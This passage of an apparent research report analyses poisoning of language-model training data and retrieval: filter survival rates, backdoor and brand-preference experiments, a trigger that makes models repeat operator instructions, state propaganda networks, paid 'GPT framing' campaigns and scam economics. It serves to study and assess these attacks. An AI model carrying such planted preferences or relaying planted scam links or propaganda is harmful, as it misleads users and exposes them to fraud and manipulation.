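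Some crawlers do run scripts. The researchers imitated one on 10,000 pages, and most of the ad slots filled. But about three quarters of the slots held the advertisement in a separate frame, whose contents browsers keep apart from the rest of the page. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but it was all automatic topic suggestions and stray computer code, not text written by advertisers.

The security design of online advertising therefore protects training data by accident. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which a site's owner publishes as normal pages, or advertisements that the owner adds directly.

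### Rewriting removes strange strings but keeps opinions

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This rewriting weakens some kinds of poison far more than others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite pages that contained planted text and then checked what was left of it.

| Planted text | Share of pages on which it survived |
|---|---|
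| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| An artificial trigger in a harmful exchange | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting is so far a fairly good defence against the rare-string backdoors that most researchers have studied. It does little against someone promoting a brand or a politician, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the message and the subject. A topic trigger would also survive, since a passage about Bitcoin is still about Bitcoin after rewriting. It is less clear whether a scam link would survive. The experiment did not include links, and a rewriting model might copy the address exactly, garble it or leave it out.

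### Coordinated text already in the training data

All these survival rates come from one open set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Researchers can use state media to check whether coordinated text reaches commercial models despite their developers' filters.

Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open multilingual training corpus, for text that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents (1.64%), about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

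They also gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from this material. The models completed 3% to 10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. The phrases were most likely in the models' training data, which suggests that commercial filters let through a good deal of coordinated text.

A government that controls newspapers can publish the same wording on thousands of respectable-looking pages, far more than a scammer can manage with a few websites or a batch of comments. The Chinese state also writes for human readers, so finding its text in a corpus does not by itself show that it tried to change models.

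Less widely used languages are more exposed because they have less other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text in FineWeb, another open collection. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 63% of the non-English Wikipedia editions they analysed were easier to poison than the English one, and that an attacker could have altered 25.3% of articles in the most exposed edition. A campaign about abortion in a small language might need far fewer pages than one in English, and the developer's staff would be less likely to read them.

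### What instruction tuning left of a brand preference

Graf and colleagues also tested how much of a planted preference survives instruction tuning. They trained separate models to favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna.

On the probability test, a score of 100% means the model always preferred the planted company. The table shows how many points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size when 0.1% of pretraining tokens were planted.

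| Weights | Conversations, before instruction tuning | Conversations, after | Plain text, before | Plain text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +19.4 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +17.4 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

Pretraining gave every model about the same preference, but instruction tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. When the poison was written as conversations, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. When it was plain text, no measurable effect remained in the two largest models.

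Even the remaining 2.6 points may be partly noise, because each score is based on only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies. At a tenth of the poisoning rate, the largest model gained slightly more after instruction tuning (3.3 points), which would be odd if the poison were causing the difference.

The poisoning rate was also very high compared with what comments could supply. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion planted tokens, or about 20 million surviving comments of the length Graf and colleagues used. By their survival estimates, the attacker would have to post around 500 million comments. The inclusion estimate therefore does not show that an outsider could reach the rate used in the main model tests.

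### Does the amount of poison matter more than the rate?

An attacker might not need to plant 0.1% of a larger corpus, because the preference before instruction tuning seems to depend more on the total amount of planted text than on its share. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens of training text per weight, so the same poisoning rate means more planted tokens for a larger model. The table pairs models that saw similar amounts of planted text in corpora of very different sizes.

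| Planted tokens | Smaller model and corpus | Larger model and corpus |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million weights, 0.01% planted: +9.5 | 709 million weights, 0.001% planted: +11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million weights, 0.01% planted: +16.0 | 1.3 billion weights, 0.001% planted: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million weights, 0.1% planted: +18.6 | 709 million weights, 0.01% planted: +17.6 |
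| About 5.6 million | 150 million weights, 0.1% planted: +20.1 | 1.3 billion weights, 0.01% planted: +18.7 |

In each row, the larger corpus diluted the poison about tenfold, but in three of the four the gain changed by less than two points. Souly and colleagues similarly found that poisoning with an invented tag took a near-constant number of documents. Boeing and Pfizer, however, are real names that appear in plenty of clean text, so this result is some evidence that a planted preference doesn't need a fixed share of all the text about its subject.

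The evidence is limited because the larger models may have learned more from each planted example. Clean pages also rarely answer questions such as which of two aircraft makers pilots prefer, so the training data may have contained few honest answers to counter the planted ones. Honest advice about where to keep Bitcoin is probably much more common. The pattern holds only before instruction tuning, which removed most of the effect from the larger models.

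### Three of four attacks survived in an earlier experiment

Zhang and colleagues got a more worrying result with the same poisoning rate. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted, and then gave the models instruction tuning and preference training on clean data. They tested four attacks separately, and three still had a measurable effect after this later training.

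The gibberish attack was the most reliable and made poisoned models produce nonsense for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. In a second attack, a trigger made the model repeat the text it had just received, which could reveal an operator's private instructions. In all but the smallest model, the trigger worked better than a handwritten request for the same text.

The attack that failed was meant to make the model answer harmful requests. The models had not learned to give coherent harmful answers even before safety training, so that training did not cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this attack needs more poisoned data. Putting a scam link inside a helpful reply would also require a coherent answer, so this failure may be more relevant to the crypto example than the successful gibberish attack.

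The attack closest to the abortion example had no artificial trigger, so anyone who asked about one of its subjects could get a biased or false answer. The planted conversations favoured one product in 50 comparisons, such as HP versus Epson printers, and gave the wrong answer in 50 factual comparisons. After all the later training, the models still leaned towards the planted side in both groups when the researchers asked new questions. One model with 7 billion weights wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both.

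The researchers tested lower poisoning rates only for gibberish, which survived later training at 0.001%, so they don't know how little poison would leave a lasting preference for a product.

### Why do the two experiments differ?

Both teams planted text making up 0.1% of training tokens to make models prefer one company over a competitor, then measured that preference by comparing the probabilities of opposite answers. The preference persisted in Zhang and colleagues' models but nearly disappeared from Graf and colleagues' larger models.

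The amount of poison does not explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues appear to have planted all 100 comparisons in the same model, which would give each about a million tokens. The largest model in the other study was trained on roughly 52 million tokens about a single pair of companies and still lost most of the preference.

Model size is not a convincing explanation either. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less, so the even larger models in the earlier study should have kept almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of size on planted beliefs.

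Differences in later training are a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues used two older public datasets, while Graf and colleagues made two passes through parts of a newer one assembled by the OLMo developers. The newer data may cover more kinds of question and so overwrite more of what the model had learned. If later training is the cause, preference training is evidently not what removes the poison, because only Zhang and colleagues used it. The models had also read different amounts of clean text for their size, from about 14 to 166 tokens per weight in one study and 40 in the other. Putting the same poisoned models through both sets of later training could separate these explanations, but neither team did so.

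In the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, the third result at 0.1%, a harmful download command survived clean post-training and worked more often in larger models. So the small effect that remained in the brand experiment doesn't represent pretraining poisoning in general.

None of these models comes close to the most capable commercial models. The largest had 7 billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues stopped its pretraining after about 5% of the normal run. It averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained original. Commercial models also go through far more post-training than these did, on data that outsiders have not seen. The extra post-training could remove more of the poison, but a more capable model might learn a planted pattern from fewer examples.

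Extending the trend from the brand experiment would be risky too. It covers five models, the largest of which had 1.3 billion weights.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones still work when training is over.

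## Has anyone tried to shape chatbots' answers by planting text?

At least two government-linked campaigns have published large amounts of text apparently meant for chatbots, and advertising firms sell a similar service to brands. Chatbots have cited some of this text after finding it on the web. There is much weaker evidence that training on any of it has changed a model.

Researchers call this kind of mass publication LLM grooming (LLM stands for large language model). The term covers text that reaches a chatbot through training, retrieval or both, so a claim of successful grooming may mean only that a chatbot found a page while searching.

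### A news network with few readers

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages, for audiences from Niger to Japan. It publishes more than 3 million articles a year, according to the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites in March 2025. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

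Researchers infer the network's purpose mainly from its design. The American Sunlight Project, which first described LLM grooming in early 2025, found the sites so unpleasant to use that it doubted people were the intended readers. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, reached the same conclusion after analysing hundreds of thousands of articles from the German edition. According to a Czech article by Centrum.cz, she found that about 80% of the edition's sources were Telegram channels and that the articles contained translation errors and faked photographs.

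The German edition published over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day. By June 2026 the average had fallen to about 100 a day, which is still high given that hardly anyone seems to read the site.

The network also makes its sites easy for software to copy. DFRLab found that the English-language site gives web crawlers a sitemap, a list of its pages, though ordinary news sites also do this to help search engines. Centrum.cz names the network's founder as Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer from Crimea who had worked in search engine optimisation and whom the EU sanctioned in July 2025. He might have built the sites to rank well in searches. Chatbots often use search engines to find pages, so the same design could also help the sites reach chatbots. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models. That is a reasonable inference from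 how the sites look and behave, but no statement of their purpose supports it.

### Forty thousand pages in a public archive

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's articles to find out whether they could enter training data. The archive contained 37 articles from the English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release holds roughly 2 billion pages, so even if one release included all the articles, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Their share of the English text about Ukraine would be larger, but DFRLab did not estimate it.

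DFRLab then looked for signs that a model had learned propaganda from the web. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it reproduced the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so they tested other material.

| Material | What Common Crawl contained | Did the model reproduce it? |
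|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 articles by November 2025 | Too recent to test |
| One article by the Russian state outlet RT, from January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| A site from Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Pages without their article text | No |
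| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, carried by Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |

The RT article repeated a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Its 17 copies apparently affected the model more than thousands of Doppelgänger pages did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because models memorise repeated text best and the Doppelgänger pages may have been mostly different from one another. Meta may also have filtered those pages out. Either way, the number of a campaign's pages in the archive is a poor guide to what a model learns from them.

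The Glassbridge news pages failed because scripts load their text, which also kept the advertisements that Graf and colleagues studied out of Common Crawl.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data and that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future answers. Its results show only that at least one major model had memorised some state propaganda. DFRLab did not test whether a model that can finish an RT article from its first sentence will also repeat the article's claim when a user asks about laboratories in Ukraine. RT published the article only about two months after ChatGPT appeared, so RT probably wrote it for human readers.

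DFRLab and Centrum.cz both cite the 250-document experiment as a reason for alarm. But that experiment used an invented tag and gibberish, so it may not apply to the war in Ukraine, about which honest writers have produced an enormous amount of text. DFRLab showed that the Pravda network's articles are available for training, but not that they have changed any model.

### A third of answers, or one in twenty?

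Most of the evidence on the network comes from asking chatbots questions. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers. Seven of them cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*.

News coverage was not always clear about how the claims had got into the chatbots' answers. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data, but the article quotes a NewsGuard statement about the chatbots' "retrieved data". The citations also suggest retrieval, since a chatbot that links to a particular news article has usually just looked it up.

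Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower figures. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

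They attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. If a user asks about an obscure accusation that only Pravda sites have reported, a chatbot's search will find little else. The table shows where the citations came from, with answer counts calculated from the study's design.

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
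| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Broad false claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Both teams asked mostly about claims that ordinary users would rarely bring up. NewsGuard tested false claims that the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. But ten of their own 13 questions were also narrow or came from NewsGuard, so their figures of 5% and 8% are no better than NewsGuard's as estimates of what a typical user sees. They present the study as a preliminary audit.

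Small changes in wording or timing also matter. The team reports in an appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, that the chatbots cited no Pravda sites when asked NewsGuard's question about whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. A writer for UTS (2025), an Australian university, later tried some of NewsGuard's questions informally and saw no Pravda links either. The chatbots cited Ukrainian news outlets and dismissed two of the false claims.

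The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. Copilot gave 104 of the answers and nearly all the Pravda citations, so it must have cited the network in close to a third of its answers. But Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, or about 14 of the 21 cases. Data voids in search results explain Copilot's citations well, but they don't obviously explain Gemini's false answers. Those could come from training data, pages that Gemini read without citing, or a tendency to agree with a question's assumptions.

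Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would make chatbots cite Pravda on all kinds of questions, not only narrow ones. That test seems too strict. A campaign that floods the web with claims nobody else covers would affect answers to narrow questions first, because little honest text competes with it there. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void deliberately, and Lawfare describes how a false story can saturate fringe sites until AI systems pick it up. A data void and grooming can both help explain the same answer, since a chatbot may use a bad source for lack of better ones when somebody planted that source to influence it.

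Their result is still reassuring in one respect. Pravda publishes three million articles a year, but none of the 96 answers about the three well-known claims, for which reliable reporting is plentiful, cited it.

### How half a million answers a month came out of four numbers

The American Sunlight Project tried to estimate how many people actually see such answers. It arrived at 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union, by multiplying four quantities for each country:

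answers per month = people who use chatbots for news × share of interest in Ukraine × prompts per visit × 0.18

The first quantity comes from a Reuters survey and population figures, the second from Google search data, and the third from a study of how people use chatbots. The last is the rate at which chatbots gave Russian-influenced answers when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, asked them about the war.

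The group calls its result a conservative baseline. It assumes, for example, that everyone who uses chatbots for news does so only once a month, which is surely too low. But other steps could make the estimate too high. Google's data gives a subject's popularity relative to the other subjects in the comparison, so comparing Ukraine with only a few subjects would inflate its share. People may also ask chatbots about different things than they look up on search engines.

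The estimate depends most on the 18% rate. Dividing 504,060 by 0.18 gives about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month. If 8% of those cited a Pravda site, as in the study by Alyukov and colleagues, the total would be about 224,000. Counting only answers that used a Pravda link to support a false claim, which were four of 416 in that study, would give about 27,000. These rates measure different things, and none comes from a random sample of real conversations. "Russian-influenced" is also broader than Pravda, and a chatbot can cite a Russian source to reject its claims. The estimate is based on what chatbots cite, so it doesn't measure any influence on training.

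NDR's journalists saw two citations of the network in answers to 30 queries, or about 7%. With so few queries, the true rate for questions like theirs could be from about 1% to 22%, so their result is compatible with both the 8% and the 18%.

Some of the clearest failures concern small countries. Centrum.cz reports that a journalist at the Estonian newspaper Postimees tested ChatGPT by asking about a local treason case and other Estonian subjects. ChatGPT repeatedly cited TASS, the Russian state news agency whose reports supply much of the Pravda network's content. Few outlets outside Estonia would cover such a case in detail, so this looks like another data void. TASS has human readers, though, and the test did not show that it wrote anything for chatbots.

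A chatbot's operator can have a much larger effect than any of these campaigns. Ihor Samokhodskyi, a researcher, asked six chatbots seven questions about well-known Russian disinformation. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% correctly and never openly endorsed the propaganda. Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, supported the propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English. In one case Alice first produced a true answer about the massacre in Bucha, then replaced it with a refusal before displaying it. Planted web pages wouldn't cause that replacement, which looks like the result of a filter that Yandex added.

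### A contract for "GPT framing"

There is direct evidence of intent behind Israel's campaign in the United States. American law requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and disclose their contracts. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered in September 2025. It had a $6 million contract through the advertising group Havas, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025).

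Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, quoted a clause under which the firm would provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The clause doesn't specify whether chatbots were supposed to find this content by searching or learn it in training. Chatbots were only one target, and at least 80% of the content was for young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, with a goal of 50 million views a month.

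The contract has since grown to $46.5 million, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which also reported that the firm had published hundreds of blog posts. Most of the firm's sites had only a few hundred visitors a month, which suggests that the posts were not written mainly for human readers.

The $46.5 million is probably the price of the whole campaign, though. In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement with seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, or $31.5 million. Havas had paid it $15 million by March, according to Ynet's *124 reports in nine days*, and the two sums add up to $46.5 million. The agreement lists every monthly payment as "Digital Advertising" and gives the purpose as a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, without mentioning chatbots. How much of the money was spent on influencing chatbots is unknown.

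Drop Site reports that the effort is working, citing disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis of chatbot answers and training data. Parscale's team also claimed success but gave no figures. Antipov (2026) reports in *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* that Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini cited the firm's sites in tests, and that Common Crawl copied pages from its ten sites 912 times between January and June 2026.

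The citations are good evidence that the sites affect chatbots' answers through retrieval. The evidence for an effect through training is weaker. Some of the 912 copies may be of the same pages, and filtering would remove many of them. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested would have kept about 13.6% of English pages, if those fared like the average page in the steps that don't concern language. At that rate, about 124 of the copies would remain. The text could influence answers this way only after a developer trained a model on that part of the archive and released it. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) describes Copilot and Gemini as already trained on data from the sites, but citations and copies in a public archive cannot establish that.

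The campaign is also more open than the Pravda network. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* notes that Parscale has been unusually transparent for a foreign agent. The clause on "GPT framing" is public because his firm disclosed it. A chatbot user who gets an answer based on one of the sites may never see that disclosure.

### An institute with 124 reports in nine days

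In August 2026 a second firm working for Israel, the New York media company Piro, began publishing on a larger scale. It runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy on behalf of LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. Hanover presents itself as a research institute, but the Guardian found no named researchers and no sign that it exists as a legal entity. Between 6 and 14 August it published 124 reports containing more than 560,000 words, according to Ynet's account of the Guardian's investigation. It released 73 of those reports over two days.

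Almost every report's title is a question much like one a user might type into a chatbot. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?* (2026) opens with the short answer that research measures the link between the two but doesn't settle the question. Search software could easily copy a summary like that into a chatbot's answer.

The slant comes mostly from framing, so a developer who filtered out false statements would probably keep most of the text. In 20 reports, Hanover responds to accusations such as genocide or apartheid by pointing out that no court has made a final ruling. In 88 reports, on subjects as different as land registration and the displacement of Palestinians in 1948, it cites the same study of antisemitic comments on European media outlets' Facebook pages. Responsible Statecraft also found reports that contradict the Israeli government. One calls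 foreign funding a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents at universities, an explanation that Israel's prime minister has promoted.

AI may have written much of the text. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the reports through an AI-text detector, which labelled 11 as machine-written with high confidence. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes a similar result for three reports with a different detector. These detectors make mistakes, but publishing 73 reports averaging almost 5,000 words in two days would be very hard without AI.

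Piro did not state in its contract that the work was meant to influence chatbots. *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the U.S. Department of Justice, includes a $900,000 work order for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", with the largest item being $400,000 for producing videos. Havas later paid another $100,000. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg says the firm's job is to publish accurate, sourced facts and counter misinformation about Israel. The Jerusalem Post examined the filings independently and also describes the work as communications for American audiences.

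Other evidence makes it very likely that Hanover's reports were meant for chatbots, though it is less direct than the clause in Clock Tower X's contract. Piro advertises a service called "AI Story Optimization" and promises content designed for the way language models judge credibility. Hanover's site also had a file that describes its contents for AI systems. The file was at first the standard one from Res, a company that helps businesses get chatbots to cite them. Res's founder had registered in July as a subcontractor on Piro's Israeli account.

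So far, any effect must have come through retrieval, because the reports are too new to have influenced the training of the chatbots that people tested in August. They also missed Common Crawl's July release. The tests themselves gave mixed results:

- Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper.
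- The Guardian asked ChatGPT for recent research by the Hanover Institute and got links to four of its reports, along with a warning about the controversy over its funding.
- Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* describes similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, none of which used Hanover as a source.

The Guardian's test is the least informative about ordinary use, because the question named the institute. Politico and Novara asked about subjects that users do bring up, but got opposite results. Both could be right, because search results change from day to day and with the wording of a question. ChatGPT's warning also shows how press coverage can work against such a campaign, since a chatbot that finds the reports may now also find articles about who paid for them.

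The reports could still enter the training data of later models. Piro was filing new material with the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) as late as 4 September. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, the think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft, considers training the more worrying route because a chatbot cannot cite the source of something it learned that way, so users couldn't check it. Material that a chatbot takes in from the web becomes training data only if a developer includes it in a training run, although Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes all such material as becoming part of the chatbot's training data.

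### Paying to be recommended

Piro and Res sell much the same service to companies. The trade calls it generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, which means getting a website to rank higher in search results. Piro tells clients that it examines the forum threads, video transcripts, product reviews and comparison sites that models read, and scores each by how much it affects what chatbots say about a brand. It then places new content on the client's site or on other sites it builds.

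Both firms advertise that they try to shape chatbots' answers, but they have an interest in exaggerating how well this works, and neither has published a controlled test. They mostly promise that chatbots will retrieve and cite a client's pages. Much of this is ordinary marketing, and a company that publishes clear, accurate information about its products also improves chatbots' answers. The practice is harder to defend when a firm builds a site that looks independent in order to praise a client.

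Commercial text can also enter a model through training. Some Glassbridge sites carried press releases that businesses had paid to distribute, and DFRLab tested whether Llama had learned any of the details. Given a company's name, Llama reliably supplied its phone number and web address. These are exact strings, like the scam addresses that Chen and colleagues found in model-written code. But the details may also have appeared on other websites. The businesses were presumably trying to reach customers and journalists, and DFRLab found no sign that they had tried to influence a model.

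The false customer-support numbers that Vigilance Security reported are closer to a deliberate attack through retrieval, but the evidence of intent is the firm's own interpretation of how the scammers spread the numbers.

### The hotline in answers about abortion pills

No one has documented a campaign to plant material about abortion to influence chatbots' answers. The best evidence is still the small test by Campaign for Accountability, in which most answers about "reversal" included the number of an anti-abortion hotline. The number could have come through training or retrieval, and the test did not show that anyone wrote the web pages behind these answers with chatbots in mind. Long before chatbots existed, crisis pregnancy centers had reason to publish such pages to reach pregnant women.

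The hotline answers fit the idea of a data void. Many organisations, including hospitals, governments and campaigners on both sides, write about abortion in general, but far fewer write about "reversing" a medication abortion, apart from those promoting it. Similarly, the questions that drew citations in the Pravda study were about claims that hardly anyone else had covered.

Researchers could test that explanation fairly easily by asking the same chatbots a range of questions, from whether abortion is safe to whether a woman can stop one after the first pill. If the hotline appeared only in answers to the narrow questions, the likely cause would be a lack of medical pages about them. Publishing more such pages could help quickly if the chatbots were finding the number by searching, but if the models had learned it in training, the pages would help only after developers trained new models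 on them.

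## Who would gain, and would it pay?

Whether an attacker would poison a common keyword depends on their goal and what else they could achieve with the same effort. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), a study of how language models could change the economics of computer crime, describes money as the typical motive for attacks and lists curiosity, ideology and spying among the others. An attacker who wants money will abandon poisoning once something else pays better, but a government or a protester may continue.

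### Fraudsters need strangers to see the link

A topic trigger suits a fraudster better than a rare string because victims bring up the topic themselves. It also reaches likely targets, since someone who asks a chatbot where to keep Bitcoin probably owns some or is about to buy it.

Crypto scammers already choose their audience by keyword. In *Give and Take*, Liu, Kappos and colleagues (2024) studied giveaway scams, which promise to double any coins the victim sends. The scammers put hashtags, such as the name of a coin, in 96% of their tweets. On YouTube, 93% of their livestreams had a crypto keyword in the title, description or channel name. A poisoned model would let scammers do similar targeting inside private conversations.

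The sums at stake are large. Americans reported $11.366 billion in crypto-related losses to the FBI for 2025, in 181,565 complaints, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). That is about $62,600 per complaint. The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true American loss at $80.7 billion, including unreported cases, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). By last January, Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, had counted $14 billion in scam payments for 2025 and thought the total could pass $17 billion, ForkLog reported.

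A planted link could not capture most of that money. Investment scams caused most of the losses in the FBI's figures, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *American Crypto Fraud Topped $11 Billion in 2025, Shattering Records*, and they usually depend on winning the victim's trust rather than on a single click.

Giveaway scams are a closer comparison, because the victim only has to visit a site and send coins. *Double and Nothing* (Li, Yepuri and Nikiforakis, 2023) found about 3,800 domains running such scams and estimated that they took $24.9 million to $69.9 million, or roughly $6,600 to $18,400 per domain. Liu and colleagues counted only payments that arrived around the time of a scam tweet or livestream. They found $2.7 million from 528 senders on Twitter and $1.9 million from 399 on YouTube.

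The income was also very uneven. Fewer than half of the Twitter-promoted domains whose payments the researchers could trace received anything, and 24 payments made up half of the Twitter revenue. Scammers in this business need many links because most links earn nothing, but poisoning would tie the scammer to one address.

### Models take months and scam sites don't last

Text planted today can only affect models that developers have yet to train. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 as the end of the model's training data and 1 September as its release date, so text planted in that data would have taken at least two months to reach users. For its predecessor, the gap was over four months, from January to 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and OpenAI announced the model about four months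 later, on 3 September, according to the model directory LLM Reference.

Those are the shortest possible waits. For a page that appeared in February, just too late for Claude Fable 5, the wait for Claude Fable 5.1 would have been about seven months.

Estimates of how long scam sites survive vary widely, partly because researchers measure from different starting points. In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) measured the time from a phishing domain's first appearance on a blocklist to its removal, which averaged 61 minutes for domains the team had not reported itself. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) covers the earlier stage, from registration to detection. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) gives a lifetime for domains in scam text messages.

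| Kind of domain | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing domains that attackers registered | Blocklisting to removal | 61 minutes (average) |
| Phishing domains that attackers registered | Registration to detection | 16.3 days (median), 206.4 days (average) |
| Domains in scam text messages | Lifetime | 118 days (median) |

The 61-minute figure is probably too short to apply generally, because Nosyk and colleagues included only domains that disappeared within a month. The gap between the median and the average in the second row means some phishing sites go unnoticed for a very long time. But even 118 days is slightly shorter than the wait for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. If a scammer launched a typical text-message domain on the last day of data collection, the domain would more likely than not be gone when the model came out.

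The delay alone might not ruin the attack, because blocklists depend largely on someone noticing a site, and people have little reason to report one that hasn't yet harmed anybody. The bigger problem comes after release, when the first victims complain. An ordinary phisher can then buy another domain. Nearly half of the malicious domains that Nosyk and colleagues examined cost $2 or less, and quick removal did little to discourage phishers, probably because even a short-lived site can steal enough to be worthwhile.

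A scammer who has poisoned a model can't switch to a new domain in the same way, because the old address is in the model's weights. The chatbot would keep sending people to a dead site, possibly for a long time, since Anthropic promises not to retire Claude Fable 5.1 before September 2027. Most payments to crypto scams also tend to arrive shortly after the scammers register the domain, according to *Tracing Cryptocurrency Scams* (2020).

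### Spam and planted comments work sooner

Someone who poisons training data waits months to learn whether it worked, while a spammer finds out within hours and can rewrite the message. If the model never produces the planted link, the attacker cannot tell whether a crawler missed the poisoned pages, a filter removed them, or post-training overrode their effect.

An attack is also likely to fail. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that text planted in comments has about a 0.13% chance per page of entering a training corpus, and the text would then still have to influence the model. The paper also notes that developers of open-data models publish their sources and filtering tools, which could help an attacker. But those models have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so there is less to gain from poisoning them.

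Manipulating retrieval is much quicker. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) describes a Cornell Tech study of research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. About 13 words of planted text got a fictional product into 38% to 51% of answers, and repeating the message across several sources raised the rate to as much as 62%. In one test, an agent recommended an invented dating app when asked about dating services for divorced men over 50.

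The researchers altered pages after the agent had retrieved them, to avoid misleading real users. Their rates therefore don't account for the chance that an agent finds the planted comment. That chance may not be small, since 16.7% to 23.4% of the addresses the open-source agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content.

A simple calculation can show which quantities matter most to a scammer:

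expected takings = chance of success × users shown the link per day × share who lose money × average loss × days the link works

All the numbers in the table are assumptions. The average loss is close to the $2,764 that ForkLog attributes to Chainalysis. Liu and colleagues found that four livestream views in 100,000 led to a victim. The table's share of users who lose money is 25 times that rate, based on a guess that someone who has asked for advice is easier to fool.

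| Assumed quantity | Poisoned training data | Pages planted for retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1% | 50% |
| Users shown the link per day | 3,000 | 300 |
| Share who lose money | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
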